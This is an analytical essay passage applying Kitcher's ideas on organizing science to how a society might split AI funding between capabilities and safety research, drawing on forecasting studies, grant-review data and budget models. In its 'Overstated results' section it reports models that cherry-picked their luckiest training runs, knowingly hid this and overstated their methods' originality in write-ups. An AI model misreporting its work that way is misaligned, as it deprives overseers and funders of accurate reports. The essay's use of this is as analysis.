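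Bedessem and Ruphy (2016), in *Serendipity*, point out that people who call research unpredictable often mix two arguments. The first is that nobody can foresee how research will be applied. Physicists developed quantum theory long before anyone used it to build a laser, so a funder who had insisted on a foreseeable use might never have paid for it. The second is that an unexpected result can open a new line of research. In the 1960s, for example, a team was studying how electric fields affect the growth of bacteria when the cells stopped dividing. Platinum from the electrode had accidentally formed a compound that prevented division, and that compound became the cancer drug cisplatin.

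The two arguments support different policies. If nobody can foresee applications, funders should pay for some general knowledge without asking what it is for. If surprises turn up during the work, scientists need permission to change direction, but someone else could still choose the goal. For example, a health ministry could fund research on cancer and let its researchers abandon their plans whenever they noticed something unexpected.

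At the end of *What Kinds of Science Should Be Done?*, Kitcher grants that the scientists may be right but finds their confidence ironic, because their evidence consists of anecdotes they would never accept in their own fields. A funder needs to know how often large benefits come unexpectedly and how often directed research fails. Suppose one curiosity-driven project in 1,000 leads to a great unexpected benefit, compared with one directed project in 500. Historians could still fill a book with true stories about the curiosity-driven successes. Kitcher compares such stories to tales of spontaneous recovery, which rarely persuade a sick person to refuse all treatment.

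If evidence showed that hunches succeed, Kitcher would accept reserving part of the budget for brilliant researchers to follow theirs, provided that an informed public made that decision. This is a fair reply to anyone who says that science must be left alone. But he has no figures on how often hunches succeed either, and his story about Morgan's fruit flies is another anecdote.

### White petunias

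Bedessem and Ruphy question whether free research produces more surprises. They define a surprise as a result that scientists cannot explain within the framework they used to plan the experiment. They argue that two habits of pure science make surprises rarer.

Pure scientists try to isolate what they are studying, which shuts out unknown causes that might affect the result. They also prefer broad theories and are understandably reluctant to give one up over a single odd finding. Physicists postulated the Higgs boson in 1964 and built machines to look for it, and few people were surprised when they found it in 2012. Applied researchers more often work in messy conditions and understand only some of the causes involved. For example, doctors who tested a drug that blocks the growth of blood vessels in tumors found that it could make tumors grow.

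By this reasoning, AI engineering should produce many surprises. Developers train large systems without a general theory of what those systems will learn, and then millions of people use them in ways nobody planned.

The best-documented case is RNA interference, a process in which cells use small pieces of RNA to silence genes. Andrew Fire and Craig Mello won the 2006 Nobel Prize for explaining it, and prominent French biologists have cited the discovery as proof that science should be free. For *L'imprévisibilité de la science*, Bedessem (2018) went back to the original papers and found two lines of work.

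One line of work was basic research. In 1984 biologists showed that they could block a gene by injecting RNA that matched the gene's messenger RNA, as existing theory implied. Over the next fourteen years Fire, Mello and others repeated this in other organisms and worked out which parts of the RNA mattered. The other line began when a plant technology company that wanted a new variety to sell paid for experiments on petunias. Carolyn Napoli, Richard Jorgensen and a colleague gave purple petunias an extra copy of a pigment gene, expecting a deeper purple, but some of the flowers came out white, which the biology of the time could not explain.

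Bedessem concludes that the surprise came from commercial research, while the basic research was predictable. He overstates how predictable the basic research was. By his own account, Fire and Mello found that double-stranded RNA was remarkably good at silencing genes, which suggested a more complicated mechanism than biologists had assumed. The case does show that a favorite example of scientific freedom is a poor one, but a single case can't show which kind of research produces more surprises, and neither can the stories on the other side.

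The petunia case is also a problem for Kitcher, because an expert estimating the project's yield in advance would have predicted prettier flowers and some sales, and missed nearly everything that made it important. The case therefore weakens the argument for trusting anyone's estimates as well as the argument for letting scientists choose the goals.

Bedessem and Ruphy advise separating the question of who sets the goals from that of how freely scientists may change their plans. A funder can choose a practical goal without dictating each step, and scientists who choose their own goals may still have to submit a rigid plan. The published version of their argument, *Scientific autonomy and the unpredictability of scientific inquiry* (2019), calls for less debate about who sets the agenda and more about how to keep science flexible. In Kitcher's terms, the public could choose the agenda and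 let researchers depart from it when they found something better, as long as somebody checked from time to time that the departures still served the public's goals.

### What grant reviewers can foresee

Grant agencies have some of the frequencies Kitcher asked for. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) asks panels of scientists to score each application and converts the scores to percentiles, where a lower number is better. Researchers can compare the scores with the publications that later came from the funded projects.

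Li and Agha (2015), in *Big Names or Big Ideas*, compared peer review scores with later publications and citations for more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with better scores consistently led to more of both, and many people took this as a vindication of peer review. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, objected that the data included many grants with scores worse than the 40th percentile, which would have no chance of funding today. They reanalyzed only the grants that scored at the 20th percentile or better. Two earlier studies, each at a single NIH institute, had found no relationship between scores and productivity.

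| Study | Grants | Did better scores predict more output? |
|---|---|---|
| National Institute of General Medical Sciences | More than 400 renewals | No |
| National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute | 1,492 | No |
| Li and Agha | More than 130,000 | Yes |
| Fang and colleagues | 102,740 of the same grants | Barely; scores explained about 1% of the variation |

In the same study, a grant picked at random from the more-cited half had a better score than one picked at random from the less-cited half about 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of zero, 17% produced no citations.

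Fang and colleagues conclude that the scores sort good applications little better than chance would, which is true of any single grant but less clearly true of a whole budget. By their figures, grants averaged 9.6 more citations for each percentile point by which their scores were better. Grants at the 5th percentile would therefore average 96 more citations than grants at the 15th, a sizable difference when the median grant had about 128. The difference is very hard to detect in individual grants, because a statistical model that predicted citations from the score had a typical error of about 600. *Research Funding*, an essay in favor of allocating grants partly by lottery, calls the differences in median output trivial, which suggests that a few very successful grants account for much of the gap in the averages. An agency that funds thousands of projects might still gain something by following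 the scores.

The studies also leave out every application that the NIH turned down. Fang and colleagues accept that reviewers can tell a sound proposal from a seriously flawed one. But reviewers can't rank the sound ones well, and ranking them is most of the job when agencies may fund as few as one application in ten. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers identify the best fifth, and that the agency then choose among those by lottery or according to its own priorities. Choosing by priorities would suit Kitcher. If experts can't say which of 200 sound proposals will do best, a funder gives up little scientific quality by choosing those that serve the public's goals.

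All these studies measure success by what other scientists published and cited. A finding's citations don't show whether it cured thousands of patients or taught people to make a weapon. The studies therefore test only the first of the three predictions, and only by scientists' own standards.

### Guessing which AI idea will work

AI research should be an easier case, because researchers often test competing methods on the same benchmarks and get an answer within days. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from conference papers, for example two methods of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules. The task was to predict which idea had done better on most of the benchmarks. They gave 45 of these pairs, all about language models, to 25 researchers with experience of the topics, with five researchers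 for each topic. They also trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the results of 6,000 older pairs and let it search papers published before a cut-off date.

| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experts | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards | 45 | 60.0% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 45 | 64.4% |
| Trained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 1,585 | 77.0% |
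| Untrained GPT-4.1 with paper search | 1,585 | 51.9% |

The experts did no better than chance. They got 22 pairs right and the trained model got 29, but with so few pairs either accuracy rate could easily be off by 15 percentage points, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair, but if they had much ability to foresee results in their own specialty, some of it should still have shown. Like the NIH grants, the ideas had already been selected, since researchers had thought them worth testing and conferences had accepted the papers.

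The contrast between the trained and untrained versions of the model is larger and rests on far more pairs. Even OpenAI's o3, a leading reasoning model at the time, did no better than guessing, so general ability was not enough. The trained model learned to predict results by seeing thousands of earlier ones. It got 63.6% right on a set of unpublished ideas, which it could not have seen in training.

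Answers in safety research are rarely so clear. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton had AI safety researchers judge model-written proposals for experiments. Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. After discussion, and counting only strong preferences, agreement rose to 68%. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs in which one proposal had scored much higher, and estimated that researchers would agree on 77% of those. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time.

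Nobody carried out the proposals, so these figures measure agreement, which may have little to do with being right. The experts whom Wen and colleagues recruited agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, yet the majority was wrong on more than half the pairs. Even 75% is not far above chance, since five people tossing coins would each agree with their own majority about 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues used agreement because they had no better measure. Much safety research is about systems that do not exist yet, or about whether a model is deceiving people, and benchmark scores cannot settle those questions.

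### Choosing experiments

Researchers can use the results of one experiment to choose the next, so they don't have to predict everything at the outset. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well people and models do this. Participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, while a separate AI agent wrote and ran the code. Each participant had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip.

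The baseline was the best attempt on each task by 24 recruited experts, who could not use AI to design their experiments. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched it with less than half the computing time, an efficiency ratio of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). For leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months.

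Jaffe and Sherburn also tested prediction directly by asking models to forecast the scores of 1,173 experiments from four of the tasks. The simplest guess is that the next score will equal the last one. Even a perfect forecaster would make some errors, because training the same model twice gives slightly different results. The best models have closed about half the gap in accuracy between the simplest guess and a perfect forecaster, and if the trend continues, models will close 90% of it by about October 2030. No human experts took this part of the test, so it does not show whether models or experts predict better.

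When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, had to work out for itself what counted as progress, and its efficiency fell by about half. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect. They also had a model classify 540 of the AI-designed solutions by originality. Most tuned or combined known methods. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' solutions. The test therefore shows skill at improving things within a few days when progress is easy to measure. It does not cover choosing which problems to work on, which is what setting an agenda involves.

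### Overstated results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a harder test by the research group Epoch AI. Human researchers had recently published a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Epoch gave two models that had never seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a method that would beat an established one. Sol achieved at best 15% of the human technique's gain, after an adjustment for how slowly its method trained, and Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

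Both models then wrote up their work as if it had gone well. They had repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the luckiest results. Their recorded reasoning shows that both recognized this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. Both also overstated how original their methods were.

The training data for a newer model, Fable 5.1, probably included the paper. The model began to build the human technique, which works, but dropped it after several bad results. Human researchers and funders can make the same mistake.

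Epoch tested only one technique, and models are improving quickly, so the 15% figure may soon be out of date. The misleading write-ups matter more for citizens. In Epoch's test, subject experts found the repeated runs by going through the records. A citizens' panel that received only the finished report would have had no way to notice them, and would have concluded that the research had succeeded.

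### Forecasts of AI progress

Experts have also made forecasts about the field as a whole, and some of these can now be checked against results. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict how AI would score on two benchmarks, MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the results on benchmarks such as MATH fell in "the far right tail" of the predictions, meaning that forecasters had thought such fast improvement very unlikely. Forecasters underestimated AI's progress again in the contest for 2023.

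It is less clear who did worst. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* singles out a group of superforecasters, people chosen for their excellent records on other questions, and reports that machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws on the same contests and says that AI experts underestimated progress even more than the forecasters did. Experts also underestimated progress in a mid-2022 survey by AI Impacts. They thought AI was years away from being able to write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out within months.

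An arbitrator who used the experts' mistaken estimates would have expected too little from capabilities research, and would have expected any dangers that come with those capabilities to arrive later than they did. Adding a fixed amount to every new forecast would be a rash correction, since people who know they have been too cautious may overcompensate. Benchmark scores also show only that a system can do something, not that anyone benefits from it.

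*AIA Forecaster* (2025) notes that experts are often poor forecasters in their own field, and that people who forecast well in one field may do badly in another. Ordinary people do better than one might expect. *Foresight Arena* (2026) gives results from ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events in the world at large. The score is the average squared difference between the probability a person gave and what happened, so lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. Superforecasters scored 0.096 and the general public about 0.121, so the public achieved more than four-fifths of the superforecasters' improvement over always answering 50%.

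In May 2026, *Foresight Arena* placed individual leading AI models at roughly the public's level on these questions. Combining models can help. In 2023, Schoenegger and Park found that GPT-4 alone did not significantly outperform always guessing 50%. A year later, Schoenegger and colleagues found that the combined forecasts of twelve models were statistically tied with those of a crowd of 925 people in a three-month tournament.

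### Where the public is at a disadvantage

Citizens are furthest behind experts at spotting projects that cannot succeed. For example, a layperson reading a plan for a safety test would probably not notice that the model being tested had already seen the answers. Once experts have removed such proposals, citizens are at much less of a disadvantage, because experts rank the remaining proposals so poorly. AI forecasters could help everyone with this ranking, since thousands of past results are available to train them. These forecasters need not belong to a large company. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes attempts to train models with 8 billion parameters for this task, and a public agency could run a model of that size on an ordinary workstation.

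None of the tests of reviewers, researchers or models measured how well they predict whether people will use a result, so there is no direct evidence that experts are good at this. Experts know best what a new system might be able to do, but a nurse may know better than its designers whether staff on a night shift would trust its advice, and a call-center worker may know which customers would refuse to talk to it. The public is therefore probably only slightly worse than experts at predicting uses a year or two away.

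For a surprise like the white petunias, there may be no disadvantage, since nobody predicted it. Combined AI forecasts have matched those of a crowd of people on general questions about the near future, so they could probably help predict which products people will adopt. That is not evidence that they can foresee uses decades away.

Harm is the hardest of the three to predict. Experts are much better than most people at seeing how it might come about, because most people could not say which step in making a pathogen is the difficult one, or how a model might learn to hide what it can do. Their advantage shrinks when they estimate how likely the harm is, because that depends partly on how criminals, companies and governments behave, and experts have no track record of predicting catastrophes. AI systems that make forecasts have the same problem. GPT-4.1 learned to compare research ideas by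 training on 6,000 known results, and no similar collection of AI catastrophes exists.

Forecasters can at least break a distant harm into nearer steps. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away and recording how accurate each type of forecaster is. A citizens' panel could use that record as a rough guide to whose estimates of a more distant danger to take seriously.

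## Dividing a budget between capabilities and safety research

However rough the experts' estimates are, the arbitrator has to turn them into a budget. In the chapter after *Organizing Inquiry*, Kitcher has the arbitrator calculate an expected value for each morally permissible way of dividing the money:

V(a) = w₁ × p₁(a) + w₂ × p₂(a) + … + wₙ × pₙ(a)

Here *a* is one way of dividing the money, such as 90% for capabilities research and 10% for safety research. Each *w* is the weight of one outcome on the public's list, positive for a cure and negative for a catastrophe. Each *p(a)* is the experts' estimate of the probability that the outcome will happen if the society divides its money that way. At each level of spending, the arbitrator picks the division with the highest V.

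The rule treats a 1% chance of losing 100 points as equivalent to a certain loss of one point. Many people would give up more than one point to avoid the gamble, and Kitcher's description of the deliberators does not show that this choice would be wrong. When there is only one possible disaster, the deliberators can account for this risk aversion by giving the disaster a larger negative weight.

### Where to put the next researcher

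Calculating V for every possible division would take a very long time. A quicker method is to keep moving researchers to the line of work where one more would do the most good, and to stop when one more would do equal good on every line. Kitcher applied this reasoning to science in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), a decade before he wrote about well-ordered science.

Kitcher imagined a group of chemists who want to find a molecule's structure and can use either of two methods. If every chemist picks the method more likely to work, nobody tries the other, and the group fails if that method fails. In one version of his model, the chance that a method succeeds is p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where *n* is the number of people using it, *p* is its chance of success with unlimited staff, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Each additional person helps less than the one before. To keep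 the algebra simple, Kitcher assumed that the two methods could not both succeed, so their chances can be added.

Suppose there are 20 chemists, *p* is 60% for the stronger method and 30% for the weaker one, and *k* is 0.2 for both.

| Chemists on the stronger method | Chemists on the weaker method | Chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 58.9% |
| 15 | 5 | 76.0% |
| 12 | 8 | 78.5% |
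| 10 | 10 | 77.8% |

The best split is 12 chemists on one method and 8 on the other. With that split, one more chemist would add about one percentage point to either method, so moving a chemist from one to the other would not help.

Kitcher also claimed, more surprisingly, that vanity might produce nearly the same result. Suppose whoever finds the structure wins a famous prize, and everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of winning it. Some chemists will then switch to the weaker method because fewer rivals are using it. With these numbers, they would stop switching when 15 were using the stronger method and 5 the weaker, which is much better for the group than having all 20 use the stronger one.

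This result depends on scientists knowing what their colleagues are doing. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists who chose between an easier and a harder project and were rewarded for how much they raised its chance of success. Most chose the harder project, which needed more people, when they could see everyone else's choice. When they could see only their neighbors' choices, more of them chose the easier project, and when their view was narrow enough, all of them did. AI companies keep much of their research secret, so their staff also have a limited view of what other researchers are working on.

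Self-interest is an even worse guide to the choice between capabilities and safety research, because the two offer different rewards. A company can sell a better model, but a team that prevents a disaster has much less to sell, and most of the benefit goes to other people, including the company's rivals. So someone has to choose the split deliberately and weight the results. At the best split, another researcher would add equal value on either side, where value is each change in probability multiplied by the public's weight for that outcome. Kitcher ended his paper by pointing to this larger problem of dividing effort among fields and among a society's other aims.

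Adding one researcher at a time can also mislead a funder, because some projects need a critical mass. Kitcher's paper includes a second curve for these cases, in which the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as researchers are added. If a project on this curve needs ten people to reach its full chance of success, the first two give it only about a tenth of that chance, and five give it half. A funder who hired two safety researchers and saw little progress might wrongly conclude that the work was hopeless. Kitcher thought laboratory directors could help because they can move a whole team at once. But Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, points out that moving scientists from one method to another is difficult in practice, and stresses the need for well-planned training. A government could therefore double its safety budget much faster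 than it could double the number of people able to do the research.

### Three budgets and two groups of experts

An invented example illustrates the expected-value rule. A society is considering three research agendas that differ in how much of the budget goes to safety. Everyone agrees on each agenda's chance of producing a large benefit, but two groups of experts disagree about the chance of a catastrophe.

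| Agenda | Safety's share | Chance of the benefit | Chance of catastrophe, group 1 | Chance of catastrophe, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.80 | 0.010 | 0.10 |
| B | 30% | 0.70 | 0.008 | 0.05 |
| C | 50% | 0.55 | 0.007 | 0.03 |

The benefit counts as 1 and the catastrophe as −L, so L is the number of large benefits that would make up for one catastrophe. An agenda's value is its chance of the benefit minus L times its chance of catastrophe. Moving from A to B lowers the chance of the benefit by 0.10. Group 1 thinks that the move lowers the chance of catastrophe by only 0.002, so by its figures the move is worthwhile only if L is above 50. Group 2 thinks the reduction is 0.05, so L has to be above only 2. Doing the same for every pair of agendas gives these results:

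| Value of L | Best agenda by group 1's figures | Best agenda by group 2's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 | A | A |
| 2 to 7.5 | A | B |
| 7.5 to 50 | A | C |
| 50 to 150 | B | C |
| Above 150 | C | C |

If L is below 2, A is the best option on both groups' figures, even though their estimates of its danger differ by a factor of ten. If L is above 50, A is not the best option on either group's figures, and if L is above 150, C is the best on both. In these cases, the public's goals are enough to choose an option, or at least to rule out A, without finding out which experts are right.

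When L is between 2 and 50, the choice between A and more safety research depends on which group one believes. For someone whose L is 10, A is worth 0.70 and B 0.62 by group 1's figures, but A is worth −0.20 and B 0.20 by group 2's. If she is unsure which group is right, she can average the two values of each agenda, weighted by how likely she thinks each group is to be right. B then beats A if she gives group 2 more than a one-in-six chance, and C beats B if she gives it more than about 74%. She can therefore think that group 2 is probably wrong and still want to triple safety's share, because choosing B loses her only 0.08 if group 1 is right, while choosing A loses her 0.40 if group 2 is right.

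Kitcher's arbitrator follows the majority instead of averaging. If 80% of informed deliberators trusted group 1 and 20% trusted group 2, Kitcher's arbitrator would choose A, while an arbitrator who averaged would choose B. Averaging seems better when one possible mistake is much worse than the other, because majority rule ignores a serious warning from a minority.

L can be measured in lives. The global health grantmaker Jacob Trefethen has listed medical technologies, such as a tuberculosis vaccine for adults, that would together save about 3.6 million lives a year, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Suppose the large benefit is getting all of these technologies one year sooner, and every life counts equally. L is then the number of people the catastrophe would kill, divided by 3.6 million. A disaster that killed a million people, the threshold in the Delphi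 study of AI risks, would have an L of about 0.3, and A would be the better choice on both groups' figures. A disaster that killed 800 million, the threshold in some forecasting tournaments, would have an L of about 220, and C would be the better choice on both. The experts would have to supply new probabilities for each size of disaster, since smaller ones are more likely. Before a citizens' panel spends days on the experts' disagreement, it could ask its members what they mean by a catastrophe and how much they would give up to avoid one.

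The example also shows that only disagreements about the differences between agendas affect the choice. If both groups raised their estimates for all three agendas by 0.05, they would consider the world more dangerous, but the best agenda would stay the same. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, found something similar in a more detailed model of an AI company that divides its computing power among capabilities research, safety research and customers. He asked whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capabilities research. The answer depended on several things, such as how much customers would value the computing power freed once capabilities research was complete, but it was the same whether the chance of catastrophe at full speed was 75% or 25%. The level of danger mattered less than it would to a citizens' panel because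 Gan fixed in advance how much service customers could lose.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Although the example assumes that money spent on safety buys only safety, safety and capabilities research overlap. For instance, companies train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Safety researchers helped develop this method so that models would do what people intended, and it also made the models much more useful as products.

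Measurements of safety can hide the overlap between safety and capabilities research. A model that knows more will usually do better on a test of whether its answers are true, so a company could report progress on safety when it had only trained a larger model. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, note that some aspects of robustness, meaning reliable behavior in new situations, improve as models grow, while others stay the same or get worse. A funder who wants to pay for progress that would not happen anyway should therefore check whether a safety score improves among models of equal ability.

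A spillover from safety to capabilities can strengthen or weaken the case for safety research. In the running example, suppose that safety research under agenda B also raises the chance of the benefit from 0.70 to 0.75. At L = 10, B then beats A if group 2 has more than a one-in-sixteen chance of being right. But greater capability may also increase the danger. If the spillover also raised group 2's estimate of the chance of catastrophe under B from 0.05 to 0.09, the required chance would be three in eight.

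Gan's model suggests that spillovers are worth investigating before setting a budget. He supposed that a regulator had to set permanent shares of computing power without knowing how safety research works, and he tried 13 possibilities for how it might work. In the ten without spillovers, the regulator's choice left the chance of catastrophe at most 0.28 percentage points higher than an informed choice would have. Once spillovers were possible, the gap could reach 5.9 points at his main budget. Learning whether spillovers existed would have removed that gap, while learning whether safety research was unproductive would not have reduced it. Spillovers matter because they change how much a rule delays progress, and so how large a share the regulator can give to safety research. The figures depend on assumed probabilities, so the comparison between the two kinds of ignorance is more useful than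 the exact sizes.

Capabilities research can help safety in return. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that smarter AI systems will be useful for safety research, so extra time is more valuable once they exist. A company could use the same reasoning to justify building the smarter system as fast as possible. But researchers would first need good grounds to trust such a system's safety work, so some safety research has to come before the systems that are supposed to speed it up. Bengio and colleagues expect that defending against misuse will require powerful AI, and they also say that researchers must first learn how to make AI safe.

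### Choosing which technologies come first

If the same knowledge can both protect and endanger people, a society may care about the order in which technologies arrive as well as how much it spends on each. Differential technological development is the policy of speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Gan traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's writing in 2002. A society could follow this policy without slowing anything down, for example by paying for a system to detect new viruses and having it in place before AI can help people design them.

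IFP applies the idea to AI in its foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of research proposals. The same ability that lets a model break into computer systems also lets it find weaknesses so their owners can repair them. How much harm this ability does may depend on whether attackers or defenders get a usable tool first. IFP's example of success is the American vaccine program during the COVID-19 pandemic, which produced a vaccine in nine months. IFP accepts that this approach will not work everywhere. A deadly virus might spread faster than anyone could distribute vaccines, so IFP would also restrict some tools and have companies that make DNA to order check their customers.

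IFP also criticizes the original idea for considering only the risks of new technologies and not the harm of delaying them. If the vaccines and other treatments on Trefethen's list would save 3.6 million lives a year, a policy that delayed them by a year would lead to that many more deaths. IFP would therefore also speed up beneficial technologies that private companies neglect, such as treatments that nobody can patent.

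The criticism applies to anyone who ranks projects by danger alone, but Kitcher's arbitrator already counts both benefits and harms. The calculation treats a delay as a lower chance of the benefit, as when the society moves from A to C. The expected-value rule can therefore allow differential technological development as one way of choosing projects, and can exclude it when the loss from delay outweighs the value of the protection.

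It is harder to tell which technologies are protective. A method for predicting what the next generation of models will be able to do could help regulators prepare, but also help companies decide what to build. Since experts predict the uses and harms of research poorly, a funder would do best to apply the policy where it is fairly clear whether the research protects or endangers. Better monitoring of AI agents, for example, probably protects more than it endangers, but nobody can say whether the same is true of a new theory of how models learn.

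### How much AI research is about safety

People often say that about 2% of AI research concerns safety. The figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research*, which counted about 30,000 safety-related articles from 2017 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues put safety at 1% to 3% of AI publications in 2023.

More recent counts are higher. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to read the titles and abstracts of every paper accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) studied papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, and used a broader category that combines safety and reliability. Gan also reports Anthropic's estimate of its own use of computing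 power.

| Source | What it measures | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| ETO | AI research articles, 2017–2022 | 2% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | 12.5% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | Papers at three conferences, 2019 | 0.3% |
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* | The same conferences in 2026, before NeurIPS | 8.3% |
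| Anthropic, as reported by Gan | Research computing power at Anthropic in one week of 2026 | About 6% |

Much of the difference comes from different definitions of safety. ETO's articles include work on gender bias and algorithmic fairness. The conference count puts fairness and truthfulness in separate categories and uses "safety" only for work on misalignment and advanced AI. So the rise from 2% to 8.3% does not measure growth. The conference figures for 2019 and 2026 use a single definition and show a large increase, but only in papers accepted at those conferences. Many safety researchers publish reports and blog posts instead.

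A field's share of papers is also a poor measure of its share of resources. One person with a laptop can write a paper, while another paper may need millions of dollars' worth of computing power. Companies also publish selectively. Finke, in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, had a language model classify 378 publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. He found that safety's share of publications was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. Readers objected that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear on a separate site that he had not searched. They also objected that companies rarely publish research that improves their best models. If companies do withhold that research, counting publications makes them look more devoted to safety than they are.

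Figures for money and computing power would be better, but they are scarcer. IFP puts funding for technical research on AI misuse and misalignment at roughly $100 million a year. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research computing power, so it excludes the power used to serve customers. It also covers only one week and relies on staff labeling their own work as best they could.

Even a perfectly accurate figure for safety's share of the budget would not show whether researchers were working on the right safety problems. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences, 657 were about interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Only nine were about control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that nobody trusts. Some of this imbalance may arise because control researchers publish elsewhere. But if control has had little attention, diminishing returns suggest that one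 more researcher might achieve more there than in interpretability, unless control is still too small to have reached a critical mass.

### Proposals for a minimum share

Bengio and colleagues call on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, an amount they describe as comparable to spending on capabilities. They count a wide range of work toward that third, including preventing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. Anthropic's 6% may leave some of this work out, so a company could be closer to a third than that figure suggests.

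They argue that these problems will probably not disappear as models improve, and that researchers have done comparatively little work on many of them, so more money may achieve a lot. That supports spending more than now, but it does not explain why the share should be a third. In the running example, the nearest agenda is B, with 30%. There is no value of L at which both groups' figures favor B. It is the best choice for someone unsure which group to believe, such as the person with an L of 10 who gives group 2 between a one in six and about a three in four chance of being right. A third may likewise be a sensible share for a divided society, as a hedge between experts who would each choose a different share.

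Other proposals set different targets. In 2023, as Gan notes, OpenAI pledged to devote, over four years, 20% of the computing power it had already secured to making superintelligent AI safe. If the company's computing power grew tenfold, that fixed amount would be only 2% of the new total. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) doesn't specify a share but calls for investment in safety research that keeps pace with advances in capabilities. If that means growing at the same rate, a company that spends 6% on safety could meet the goal forever by staying at 6%.

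The AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 25% of their computing power on safety research and at least 70% on serving customers, which would leave at most 5% for capabilities research. The group admits that a regulator would struggle to enforce the safety minimum. Most research will probably mix safety and capabilities, and companies know far more than regulators about what their experiments are for. A company could meet part of its quota by relabeling existing projects as safety research.

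The group's solution is to make companies publish the code and results of everything they count as safety research. A company that used this computing power to improve its products would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best models and methods out of safety experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the systems people use. So the group would begin with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little damage if companies wasted it, and raise the minimum if the research proved useful. In estimating the effect of the full plan, the group assumes that the 25% spent on safety would advance capabilities as much as another 5% spent on them directly. On that assumption, spillovers would double the effort going into capabilities.

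A constant share may also put the effort in the wrong years. The AI Futures Project objects that a fixed limit on capabilities research gains most of its extra time early on, when AI is still relatively weak, although time would be more valuable later. Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about safety research. In his main case, a company that held safety at 14.8% of its computing power would face a 57.7% chance of catastrophe. If it used 25.8% for safety until capabilities were 30% of the way to their final level, and 5% after that, the chance would fall to 52.1% at the same cost to customers. Early knowledge protects people for longer if it still applies to later systems, as Gan assumes in that case. The argument for doing safety research early is much weaker if most of today's findings stop being true when models change.

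In a separate proposal on AI that automates AI research, IFP suggests a conditional rule instead of a fixed share. Experts would specify in advance which activities could pose severe risks, and at what threshold. If a company passed the threshold, policymakers would give it incentives to move resources from those activities to safety research, defenses for society or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The rule would suit people who doubt that the danger is near, because it would require little of them if they were right. But a safety team takes time to assemble, so a company that started hiring only after passing the threshold might be too late.

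All these rules tie safety spending to the size of something else, such as a company's research budget or the power of its models. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones starts instead from what people would pay to stay alive. He infers from the value people commonly place on their own safety that a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death, more than a year's average output per person. If AI posed that risk over the next 20 years, spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of the scenarios Jones modeled, at least 1% of GDP a year was worth spending, even with no value placed on future generations.

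One percent of American GDP is about $300 billion, roughly 3,000 times IFP's figure for technical safety research. Jones's total covers every way of reducing the risk, so research would receive only part of it. No research field could grow 3,000-fold in a few years without wasting most of the money. For the next several years, the number of people who can do useful safety research may limit spending more than any share that citizens would choose.

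## Ruling out some AI research altogether

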